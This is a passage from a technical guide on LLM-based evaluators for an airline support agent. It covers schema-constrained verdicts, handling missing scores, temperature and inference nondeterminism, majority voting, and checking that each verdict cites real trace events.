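| all others | 0.05 | No | 0 |

Rescaling keeps the proportions between the allowed options, so "fail" is still two and a half times as likely as "pass", but the record no longer shows that the model gave 15% to "partial". In an extreme case, the model might give 2% to "pass", 1% to "fail" and nothing to the other permitted verdicts. Rescaling then raises "pass" to 67%, although the model gave 97% to answers that the form does not allow. The prompt should therefore list and explain the permitted verdicts, so that the model puts most of its probability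 on them before rescaling.

Verdicts that span several tokens can cause a subtler distortion. Suppose the list contains "cannot_tell" instead of "unclear", and the model gives a probability of 0.3 to "pass", 0.3 to "fail" and 0.4 to "cannot". Without the constraint, it would follow "cannot" with "_judge" 90% of the time and "_tell" 10% of the time, so "cannot_tell" would make up 0.04 of the 0.64 probability on valid answers, or about 6%. The grammar permits only "_tell" after "cannot", so the model returns "cannot_tell" 40% of the time. Short, ordinary verdict words that start differently reduce this risk.

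The method guarantees the form of the record, with some exceptions. A refusal may not follow the schema, and a reply that reaches its length limit may stop in the middle of a field. Anthropic also notes that a model may change the capitalisation of a permitted value, so programs should ignore case when comparing verdicts. OpenAI's schemas support minimum and maximum values for numbers, but Anthropic's do not, so a scale from 1 to 5 in an Anthropic schema has to list all five values.

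Constrained decoding does not guarantee a correct verdict. If the evaluator passed the forbidden cancellation and gave "the customer had insurance" as its reason, the record would still satisfy the schema. OpenAI warns that structured outputs can still contain mistakes.

Changing the method of getting a structured score can also change the evaluator's verdicts. When a team turns on structured outputs, Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the format, so the evaluator receives different instructions even if the team hasn't changed its own prompt. The team should test the new configuration against the golden set, as it would any new evaluator.

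### Whether strict formats lower accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) reported that format restrictions made language models worse at reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Strict JSON helped on some classification tasks, which are closer to choosing a verdict. Part of the harm to reasoning came from the order of the output. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON reply, so it answered without working through the problem.

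Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, replied later that year in *Say What You Mean*. He argued that the original comparison used worse prompts for the structured condition. When he reran three of the reasoning tasks on a small Llama model with better-matched prompts, the structured answers were slightly more accurate than the free-form ones. His company has a commercial interest in that result, but *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) also reported improvements of up to 4% from constrained decoding.

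*CRANE* (2025), by Banerjee and colleagues, helps explain the conflicting results. They argue that a grammar which permits only the final answer removes the intermediate steps a model uses to solve a problem. Their method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the parts that need it. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over the alternatives they tested.

The evidence therefore supports letting the evaluator reason before its verdict more than it supports avoiding schemas. However, these experiments used mathematics, logic and similar puzzles, and an evaluator that reads a long trace may behave differently. The airline can test this by comparing two versions of the evaluator on its 90 development episodes. One fills in the form directly, and the other writes a free-text assessment that a second call converts into the form. If the second version agrees with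 the gold labels no better than the first, the extra call is not worth its cost.

### Binary verdicts, anchored scales and free scores

A binary verdict suits a rubric that asks a yes-or-no question, as the airline's does. Evaluators that choose from fixed categories can also agree closely with people. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) used two evaluators to decide whether models had complied with or refused requests involving research misconduct. On a sample of 1,000 responses, the evaluators' agreement with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.857 and 0.868, while agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894.

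A binary verdict doesn't record differences of degree. If the airline wants to know how clearly its agent explains a refusal, a pass mark would treat a barely adequate explanation and an excellent one alike. An anchored scale, which defines its levels with written descriptions, can record the difference. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used such scales to study simulated safety audits, in which one model tests another for dangerous behaviour. The evaluators rated features of each audit from 1 to 10 and cited the messages behind each rating. On the scale for build-up, 1 means the main test comes almost immediately and 10 means a long series of ordinary exchanges comes first.

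Those descriptions define only the two ends of the scale, so the rubric doesn't distinguish a 6 from a 7. That is tolerable for comparing averages over hundreds of audits. A team that wants people and the evaluator to agree on individual episodes should use fewer levels and describe each one. For the airline's explanations, three levels would be enough: the agent gives no reason, gives a reason without the relevant rule, or gives both the reason and the rule.

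Someone must decide what free numerical scores mean, even though they look more precise. In the slide-deck study, the evaluator gave each deck both a total score and a verdict. A cut-off at 70 reproduced the verdict in 86% of 153 judgements by a Claude Opus model, but both verdicts occurred at totals between 56 and 79. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same judgements, so 86% is probably a little optimistic. A Claude Sonnet model returned "send as is" in 7 of 34 cases, always with a total of at least 92. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* gives good reason to ask for a verdict directly if a decision depends on it, and to reserve the score for ranking or tracking small changes.

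When a model fills in a form with many scores in one call, the scores can influence one another. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids this but costs more.

### When the evaluator returns no score

Some episodes will have no score, because the evaluator refused, ran out of space or returned output the parser could not read. On Claude models, a refused request comes back with the same status code as a successful one, so a program that watches only for errors will miss the refusal. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that their evaluator never scored two of the six safety items in a Portuguese benchmark, whatever the answer. Their software had silently dropped those items, and they had to correct eight earlier reports.

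In the audit study, the two evaluators differed widely in how often they declined to rate a transcript. Claude Opus 5 declined 126 of 893 (14%), mostly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. Ahlqvist and colleagues averaged the two ratings where both were available, used the single rating where one was missing, and dropped transcripts that had neither. At least 117 of the final ratings therefore came from GPT-5.6 Sol alone. If it rated transcripts one point higher than Opus 5 on average, those 117 ratings would be about half a point too high compared with the rest.

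Missing scores bias an average when the unscored items differ from the scored ones, as they often do. In the dental study, missing scores clustered in particular evaluators and measures and, for one evaluator, in longer prompts. Cancellation requests rarely involve weapons, so the airline's missing scores more likely come from long, complicated episodes, which the agent probably fails more often.

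Suppose the evaluator returns no score for 20 of the 200 golden episodes, of which people passed 8 and failed 12, and that it judges the other 180 correctly. The true pass rate is 80%, but the reported rate depends on what the team does with the gaps:

| Treatment of the 20 episodes | Calculation | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 152 / 180 | 84.4% |
| Count them as fails | 152 / 200 | 76% |
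| Count them as passes | 172 / 200 | 86% |

If *m* is the share of items without a score, discarding the unscored items shifts the average by *m* times the difference between the scored and unscored items' true averages. Here that is 0.1 × (0.844 − 0.40), or 4.4 percentage points. Filling the gaps with a default value shifts the average by *m* times the difference between the default and the unscored items' true average. The two defaults also give the lowest and highest possible pass rates, so a team that cannot obtain the missing verdicts can report the range from 76% to 86%.

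Retrying until the evaluator returns a score introduces a bias if the chance of getting a score depends on the verdict. Suppose the evaluator would return "fail" in 60% of attempts at a difficult episode and "pass" in 40%. Explaining a failure takes more words, so half of the failing attempts hit the length limit, while every passing attempt finishes. Of all attempts, 40% end in a pass, 30% in a fail and 30% without a verdict. A program that retries until it gets a verdict will therefore record a pass 57% of the time instead of 40%. Raising the length limit addresses the cause. Retrying is safe for errors unrelated to the content, such as a dropped connection.

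A team can compare two versions of an agent using only the episodes that the evaluator scored for both. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this in their main comparisons, dropping a scenario from every method if the evaluator refused it under one. This keeps the comparison fair, but the result covers only the scenarios that the evaluator scored under every method. Agreement between evaluators has the same limit. In SciIntBench, the 96.3% agreement covers only the 20,548 of 21,600 responses with valid verdicts. The two evaluators completed 99.5% and 95.5% of their judgements, and Meguimtsop and colleagues chose the more complete one for their main results.

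For the airline, a person should judge the episodes the evaluator cannot score, and the team should report how many there were under each criterion. On the golden set, a missing verdict has to count against the evaluator. If the evaluator returns verdicts on 34 of the 40 labelled failures and fails 30, its fail recall is 30 out of 40 (75%). Dividing by 34 would give 88%, but would leave out the six failures it missed by returning no verdict.

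## Setting the temperature to zero and measuring repeatability

A schema fixes the form of a verdict, but the same evaluator may still pass an episode on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Much of this variation comes from the way a language model picks its words. At each step the model computes a raw score *z*<sub>i</sub> for every token in its vocabulary, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how those scores become probabilities:

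*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is exp((*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/*T*), so lowering *T* increases the ratio in favour of the higher-scoring token. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, a rule called greedy decoding.

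### How a near-tie disappears

Suppose the airline's evaluator is about to fill in the verdict field, and only "pass" and "fail" have scores high enough to matter. In one episode, "pass" scores 2.0 and "fail" scores 1.9. In another, "pass" scores 6.0 and "fail" scores 1.0.

| Temperature | Chance of "pass", scores 2.0 and 1.9 | Chance of "pass", scores 6.0 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 99.3% |
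| 0.1 | 73.1% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the evaluator would return "fail" on the first episode 47.5% of the time, so a few repeated runs would show that it is a near-tie. At zero, the evaluator returns "pass" on both episodes every time, so repeated runs can't distinguish them.

At a temperature of zero, a small numerical change can also reverse the verdict in a near-tie. If the scores move from 2.0 and 1.9 to 1.94 and 1.96, the verdict flips, while at a temperature of 1 the chance of "pass" only falls from 52.5% to 49.5%. Rounding alone can cause changes of this size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which many models run, the representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Scores of 20.0 and 19.9 give the same probabilities as 2.0 and 1.9, because only the difference counts, but that difference of 0.1 is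 smaller than the gap between representable numbers.

### Why zero is not deterministic on a shared server

Commercial services often return different replies to identical requests, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause to the way servers group requests.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got the same bits each time. For ordinary text generation, it rejects the popular explanation that results vary because a GPU's many cores finish, and so add numbers,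 in an unpredictable order.

The batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, varies with how many other customers are using the service at that moment. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server would repeat its output exactly if every customer sent the same requests again, but one customer can't arrange that. The order of addition can also change with how the server divides up a long prompt or reuses a stored part of it.

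To measure the effect, the company asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

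Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, and eighty different explanations could all end in the same verdict, so a count of distinct texts overstates the problem for an evaluator. But an evaluator that explains itself first chooses hundreds of words before it reaches the verdict field, and a different word early on may lead it to different evidence. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that small rounding differences near the start can lead reasoning models to different chains of reasoning. The study ran greedy decoding in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% between them.

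### How often evaluators change their verdicts

Yagubyan measured the effect on verdicts directly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1 and 10 times at zero. The flip rate of a question is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

| Evaluator | Mean flip rate at 1 | Mean flip rate at 0 |
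|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

The averages don't show how much the flip rate differed between easy and hard questions. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 10 of the 29 questions, but its flip rate exceeded 20% on eight others. At zero, it was still inconsistent on seven questions, and its flip rate reached 50% on one of them.

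Yagubyan attributes the flips at zero to the servers, but changes in answer order could also have caused them. The main runs shuffled which answer came first. If the runs at zero did too, an evaluator that always preferred the first answer would have a flip rate near 50%, even if it were perfectly deterministic. The fall between the two columns is also slightly exaggerated, because short series understate the flip rate. A fair coin would have a flip rate of about 44% over 50 tosses and 38% over 10. The question pairs were deliberately close in quality, and both models are now old, so the figures are better evidence that flips still occur at zero than of how often a current evaluator would flip.

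*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models as graders of Thai bar-exam essays: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Only one was effectively deterministic over three repeats at temperature zero.

### Measuring repeatability on the golden set

The airline can measure its own evaluator's repeatability by scoring each of the 200 golden episodes five times. The airline should spread the runs over different hours and days, since runs sent together may be processed under the same server conditions.

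Suppose an evaluator judges 200 episodes five times each. All five verdicts agree on 180 episodes, ten episodes split four to one, and ten split three to two. The five runs form ten pairs per episode. A four-to-one split contains four pairs that disagree, and a three-to-two split contains six. Across the set, 100 of 2,000 pairs disagree, so two runs of this evaluator give the same verdict 95% of the time. The mean flip rate, calculated as in Yagubyan's experiment, is 3% for the same data, so anyone reporting repeatability has to state which measure they used.

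The team should then separate the episodes by gold label. If 12 of the 20 unstable episodes are among the 40 failures, the evaluator is unstable on 30% of failures but only 5% of passes. An overall figure of 95%, or even the 98.2% self-agreement of Im's evaluator, can hide instability on the failures, where the verdicts matter most.

### Models that no longer accept the setting

Teams increasingly cannot set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's release notes, *Claude Platform* (2026), state that Claude Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7 before it, returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out for those models too. Claude Opus 5 restricts the temperature even when developers disable reasoning, which it allows at most effort levels.

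OpenAI tells developers in its guide to the GPT-6 family to remove the temperature setting unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. An airline could therefore run Terra without reasoning at temperature zero, but it might gain a little repeatability and lose more accuracy. It can find out by running both configurations on the development episodes.

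The same guide says the option to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens is no longer available. With that option, a team could have read the 52.5% and 47.5% from a single run. For a reasoning evaluator, those probabilities would be less informative anyway, because the uncertainty is in which line of reasoning it follows, and only repeated runs can show that.

A team that cannot set the temperature should still fix every setting it can. Effort, which controls how much a Claude model reasons, defaults to medium on Opus 5.5 and to high on Fable 5.2. If the team switches between these models without setting effort, both the model and the effort level change.

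### Repeated scoring

The usual substitute is to score each episode several times and take the most common verdict. If each run independently returns "pass" with probability *p*, the chance that a majority of three runs does so is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Longer series follow the same pattern:

| Chance of "pass" in one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
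| 90% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

Voting works well on episodes where the evaluator already leans clearly one way, but hardly at all on near-ties. The same is true in Yagubyan's data, where one run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and 11 were needed for 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs did not reach 95% on the hardest. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the smaller samples came from the same 50 runs that supplied the reference verdict.

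Running the evaluator 11 times on every episode would waste most of the money. The airline could instead run it three times, accept unanimous verdicts, and add eight more runs only where the three disagree. If 20 of the 200 golden episodes split, that takes 760 calls instead of 2,200. However, three matching verdicts are weak evidence of repeatability. An episode with a 70% chance of "pass" returns them 37% of the time, and one with a chance near 50% does so about 25% of the time. If the verdicts are still almost evenly split after 11 runs, a person should judge the episode, since another run would add little.

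For graded scores, the team can use the median instead of a vote. If five runs give an explanation 7, 7, 8, 7 and 2, the median is 7 and the average is 6.2, because the stray 2 lowers the average but not the median. The team should publish the spread beside the median. In Yagubyan's experiment, where the same models also scored answers from 1 to 10, repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A single score therefore had a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way, while the average gap between the two competing answers was under 0.4.

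### Deterministic servers and stored verdicts

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can remove the variation at its source by using batch-invariant routines, but these are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a single GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of the lab's two deterministic versions, which it had made little effort to optimise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on that work and reported a slowdown of about 34%.

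The guarantee holds only on one type of hardware. If the team moves the evaluator to a newer generation of GPU, the sums may round differently and some near-ties will flip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes ReproFuse, a system that produces bit-identical results across GPU generations by limiting all arithmetic to one standardised operation. Running the model in 32-bit precision is a simpler precaution. It shrinks the rounding errors and makes flips rarer, but needs more memory and time.

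Storing verdicts works with any model. The airline saves each verdict with the trace, prompt version, model name, settings and date, and looks it up when someone asks for the episode's score again. Last month's pass rate therefore stays the same when someone recalculates it. A stored verdict is still a single sample and is no more reliable for being stored, so repeatability tests must bypass the store and call the model again.

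### Zero temperature or sampling

Setting the temperature to zero is meant to make runs comparable. Suppose the evaluator is equally likely to pass or fail 20 of the airline's 200 golden episodes and is certain of the rest. At a temperature of 1, the number of passes varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 episodes. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.2 episodes, or 1.6 percentage points. Rescoring the same traces could therefore raise the pass rate by two points even though nothing had changed. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, the difference would be zero.

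Setting the temperature to zero helps less when the team compares two prompts. Rewording an instruction will probably change the evaluator's verdict on some items where two labels were nearly tied. Greedy decoding makes each prompt's result reproducible, but the gap between the two results still depends partly on luck. Averaging several sampled runs per prompt reduces at least the luck that comes from random draws.

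Sampling also preserves information about the evaluator's uncertainty that greedy decoding discards. If the evaluator has a 52.5% chance of answering "pass" on each of 20 episodes, greedy decoding passes all 20, while sampling passes 10.5 on average. If people would pass about half of those episodes, greedy decoding overstates the airline's pass rate by nearly five percentage points, but if they would pass all 20, sampling understates it by about as much.

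The airline can use the golden set to check whether disagreement between runs predicts errors. Suppose the majority verdict is wrong on 8 of the 20 episodes where the runs disagree and on 9 of the 180 where they agree. The error rate is then 40% when the runs disagree and 5% when they agree, and a person who reviewed only the 20 disputed episodes would catch 8 of the 17 errors. If the error rates were similar in both groups, disagreement would not help find errors, and the airline could stop paying for repeat runs.

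Most teams can sensibly use temperature zero for routine scoring if the model accepts it, and measure the spread separately with repeated runs on the golden set at the ordinary temperature. If the model rejects the setting, they can run the evaluator three times per episode, store the majority verdict as the routine score, and use the individual votes to measure the spread.

### Why repetition does not correct a biased verdict

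Repetition can't fix the other nine errors in that example, because the evaluator made them the same way every time. Voting can even make a biased evaluator worse. Suppose a friendly closing message sways the airline's evaluator, so that on certain forbidden cancellations it returns "fail" in only 30% of runs. A majority vote over three runs catches 21.6% of these episodes, and a vote over 11 runs catches only 7.8%. If ten of the 40 labelled failures are of this kind and the evaluator always catches the other 30, its verdicts become more repeatable with 11 runs, but its expected fail recall drops from 82.5% with one run to 77%. Setting the temperature to zero has the same effect as voting over a very large number of runs, and the evaluator misses all ten.

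Repeated runs also show only the effect of chance, because everything else about the evaluator stays the same. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, with 20 runs for each model and prompt. The majority verdict changed with the wording in 5 of 20 comparisons. In those five, running either prompt more times would have made its majority verdict look more reliable without revealing that the other prompt produced a different one.

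Asking different models does not necessarily help either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models and three qualified examiners grade the same bar-exam answers. A few answers reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law, and the official grading rules did not specify how to treat the omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. On average, 22 of the 26 models marked close to the first two examiners, and none reproduced the third's marks. Polling all the models would have shown near-consensus on how to mark these answers, even though the examiners disagreed.

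## Binding each score to real events in the record

Repeated runs show how consistently an evaluator reaches a verdict, but not whether anything in the episode justifies it. An evaluator could pass the forbidden cancellation five times out of five on the grounds that "the customer had insurance", although the booking record shows none. To catch such errors, a team can require the evaluator to cite the trace entries behind each judgement and have a program check those citations before it accepts the verdict.

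### The procedure

1. When an episode ends, a program gives every message, tool call, tool result and data change a permanent identifier. It does this before anyone shortens or filters the trace, so that event 7 remains event 7 in every version.
2. The evaluator reads the numbered entries. With each verdict it returns the identifiers of the events it relied on and a short passage copied from each. If it fails the agent, it also copies the sentence of the policy that the agent broke.
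3. A program looks up each citation. It rejects the record if an identifier does not exist, if a passage does not appear in the cited event, or if the quoted rule does not appear in the policy.
4. The evaluator gets one more attempt, with a message that names the faulty citation.
5. If the second attempt also fails, the program discards the verdict and sends the episode to a person.

The evaluator's form needs one more field for the quoted passages. The program should look for each passage only in the cited event, because a word such as "cancelled" may appear in many places in the trace. It should also set a minimum length, or the evaluator could pass the check by quoting "the". The program can ignore differences in spacing, but it should reject a passage if any words or numbers differ from the event's text.

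One retry is enough to repair a copying slip. Further retries would bias the result towards whichever verdict is easiest to cite.

### Existence, quotation and support

A citation raises three questions: whether the event exists, whether the evaluator quoted it correctly, and whether it supports the verdict. Code can answer the first two. Suppose the trace of the forbidden cancellation has ten events, and four evaluators judge it:

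| Verdict and evidence | Event exists? | Quotation matches? | Supports the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass. Event 14: "insurance: yes" | No | – | – |
| Pass. Event 4: "insurance: yes" | Yes | No, event 4 reads "insurance: no" | – |
| Pass. Event 8: "status: cancelled" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fail. Event 4: "insurance: no"; event 7: "cancel_reservation" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program rejects the first two records and accepts the others, although the third is wrong. Event 8 is real and the quotation is exact, but it proves only that the cancellation took place. The verdict depends on whether the policy allowed the cancellation, and the evidence for that is in event 4.

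Other cases are less obvious. If the customer had written "I'm fairly sure I have insurance" at event 6, an evaluator might cite that message and pass the episode. The message would be real too, but the booking record would contradict it. The airline can prevent this mistake by having the program require that a claim about insurance cite the result of a booking lookup, and that a claim that the agent cancelled cite a successful cancellation call. Some questions of support still need a reader, such as whether the customer's policy covers her reason for cancelling.

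In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) measured how often evaluators give explanations that don't support their judgments. They had open-weight models judge individual steps by customer-service and coding agents, then had people review each step that a model flagged as an error. For the strongest evaluator, reviewers agreed that about 88% of the flagged steps contained an error, but accepted its explanation for only about 65%. Nearly a quarter of its flags therefore marked a real error with an explanation that reviewers rejected. An existence check would have caught none of these, because every flag referred to a real step. The reviewers did not look for errors in episodes without flags, so the figures do not measure how many errors the evaluators missed.

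Collecting evidence in a separate step before the verdict may help. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, the evaluator first lists what is visible in the screenshots and is not allowed to decide yet whether the agent succeeded. It then matches the agent's claims to that list and checks whether the evidence supports them. The agent's own reasoning counts as evidence only if the screen shows the same information.

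The airline could add an inexpensive test of its own, in which a second call to the same model receives only the cited events and the policy, without the first verdict, and judges whether the agent was right. The model could not tell from event 8 alone, which would expose the gap in the third record. It may make the same misreading in both calls, however, so people should still read a sample of accepted verdicts. This is easier if the golden set's reviewers recorded the events behind each gold label, because the team can then check whether the evaluator relied on the same ones.

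### Graders with separate views

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MTVA-Bench*, built a benchmark around checked citations. It tests the language model inside a telephone agent, which reads a transcript of the caller's words, uses tools, and writes replies for a speech program to read aloud. Another model plays the caller, and simulated tools answer the agent's requests. There are 490 scenarios for 49 agents in seven languages. Three graders score each saved call, and each sees only part of the evidence:

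- A program compares the agent's tool calls with the expected ones, including their arguments and order, and checks that the agent avoided prohibited calls.
- A scenario evaluator judges what code cannot, such as whether the caller consented or whether the agent's claims match the tool results. It receives the agent's instructions, the numbered transcript, the tool events, the caller's known facts and the program's findings, but not the program's verdicts or the weight of each criterion.
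- A conversation evaluator judges how the call went, for example whether the agent remembered earlier answers. It never learns the caller's goal, the expected actions or the task score, and reads the instructions only for rules about language and required wording.

The separation is meant to stop one judgement from influencing another. In the airline episode, the customer and agent part on good terms, and an evaluator that grades both courtesy and adherence to policy may excuse the cancellation because the conversation ended pleasantly. Mishra and colleagues did not compare their arrangement with a single combined evaluator, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

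Both evaluators must cite a real message or tool event for every judgement. The scenario evaluator must also return each criterion exactly once, in order, and quote word for word any instruction it marks as broken. A program checks these rules, allows one retry if a response breaks them, and discards the response if the retry also fails. Where the data are enough to determine whether a criterion applies, code does so, and the evaluator's answer must match.

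The criteria are checked in a similar way. If a criterion depends on the agent's instructions, it includes an exact excerpt from them, and a program checks that excerpt against the full text before the benchmark runs. This keeps the agent from being penalised for breaking a rule it never received. The airline would need the same safeguard after a policy change, when an old criterion might still quote last year's rule.

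The scenario evaluator may also report up to five violations per call that no criterion covers. These do not affect the score. Mishra and colleagues compared 12 of them with the traces and found all of them justified. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if a fifth of all such reports were wrong, a random sample of 12 would still contain no wrong ones about 7% of the time. The audit was also not blind.

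### Pairs of traces with one planted defect

To test whether the evaluators also read the evidence correctly, Mishra and colleagues built nine pairs of traces. Each pair has a clean version and a version with one planted defect, such as acting without the caller's consent or claiming a success that no tool result supports. The evaluators, both Claude Opus 5 in the main study, judged each of these traces three times.

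Four pairs tested the program and the scenario evaluator, which produced all 36 expected labels. The other five tested the conversation evaluator. It gave the intended score in all 15 ratings of the planted defects and in 13 of 15 ratings of the clean versions, and was off by one point in the other two. However, five of the twelve ratings that the defects were not supposed to affect also changed. Mishra and colleagues expected some of these changes because one behaviour can affect two ratings. The tests also predate their final rules for assigning each defect to a single rating.

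The 36 labels come from only eight traces, and the three repetitions mostly test repeatability, so there is less evidence than the counts suggest. The pairs show that the evaluators respond to nine particular defects, but not how accurately they score the 490 ordinary scenarios. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that no blinded human rating has yet confirmed the evaluators' scores. They call for a study in which people label the same calls, in every language, without knowing which model produced them.

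Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows why each faulty run needs to be paired with a clean version. In a simulated support desk, a scripted agent always follows the correct procedure, and a program plants one fault at a time, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Mohammadi had evaluators judge 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, then calculated each evaluator's "paired discrimination", which is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of their clean versions it flags.

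| Evaluator | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | +16 points |
| Same model, sees and checks every step | 86% | 0% | +83 points |
| 8-billion-parameter model, sees and checks every step | 99% | 100% | −1 point |

The last column compares each fault with the run it came from and covers only the 251 faults whose clean version was in the test, so it differs from simple subtraction. The small model flags everything, so it would look excellent on the faulty runs alone. The first evaluator is also weaker than it looks. For four of the six types of fault, the reply was identical to the clean one, so the evaluator could not tell the runs apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type, because it flagged their clean versions just as often.

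When the larger model checked every step, it raised no false alarms and caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. It was much worse at spotting promises the agent had invented in its reply. It caught one of the four invented promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. These results come from two small models and artificial faults, so a current evaluator may do better or have different weaknesses.

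The airline can easily make its own pairs. It takes an episode in which the agent properly cancelled an insured ticket and changes "insurance: yes" to "insurance: no" at event 4. The verdict should change from pass to fail, and the evaluator should cite event 4. If the agent later writes "since you are insured", someone must edit that line as well, or the contradiction will give the evaluator an extra clue. Some of Mohammadi's faults had this problem because the reply still stated the correct refund after the agent had paid out a different amount.

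### Im's comparison of disagreeing evaluators

Im studied evaluators that could see the relevant tool calls but did not have to cite them. The main evaluator, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcripts of all 2,160 airline and retail episodes and gave each a verdict with a reason. Its self-agreement was 98.2%, but it matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

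The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so Im also compared the evaluators with the 120 human-labelled episodes. The two labellers did not see the automatic verdicts. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had made the right decision about changing data. In 11 episodes the agent made a forbidden write, meaning it changed the database when it should not have. The evaluator passed all 11, and still passed 10 when Im removed the limits on the length of its input. With the policy document in the prompt, it passed all 11 with or without those limits.

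Im also tested a rule that involves no model. It compares whether the task called for a write with whether the trace records one, and fails the episode if the two differ. These are the results on the labelled episodes, with full transcripts for the models:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on task correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
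| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

The write rule caught all 11 forbidden writes by definition. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write if people judged the decision wrong and an unexpected write had occurred, and the rule flags every unexpected write. The rule's other results are more informative. People judged the decision about changing data wrong in 53 episodes, and the rule caught 24 of them, 11 with forbidden writes and 13 in which the agent left out a required write. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time, and the rule checks neither.

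The only gold information the rule needs for each task is whether the correct handling includes a write. The benchmark's scoring needs much more, including the correct final state of the database. Im suggests that a live service could specify the expected write for each type of request, but this would not work for the airline's cancellations, because the same request may call for a write or a refusal. The airline would have to apply its policy to each booking to find out which. A program can do all of this except decide whether the insurance covers the customer's reason.

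An evaluator tested only on failures can look more accurate than it is. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that people had judged correct in every respect. The labellers had agreed to forgive missteps that the agent corrected before the conversation ended, and the evaluator may have counted these as violations. If it had cited a rule and an event for each failure, people could have sorted the 40 into forgiven missteps, misread rules and violations that the labellers had missed.

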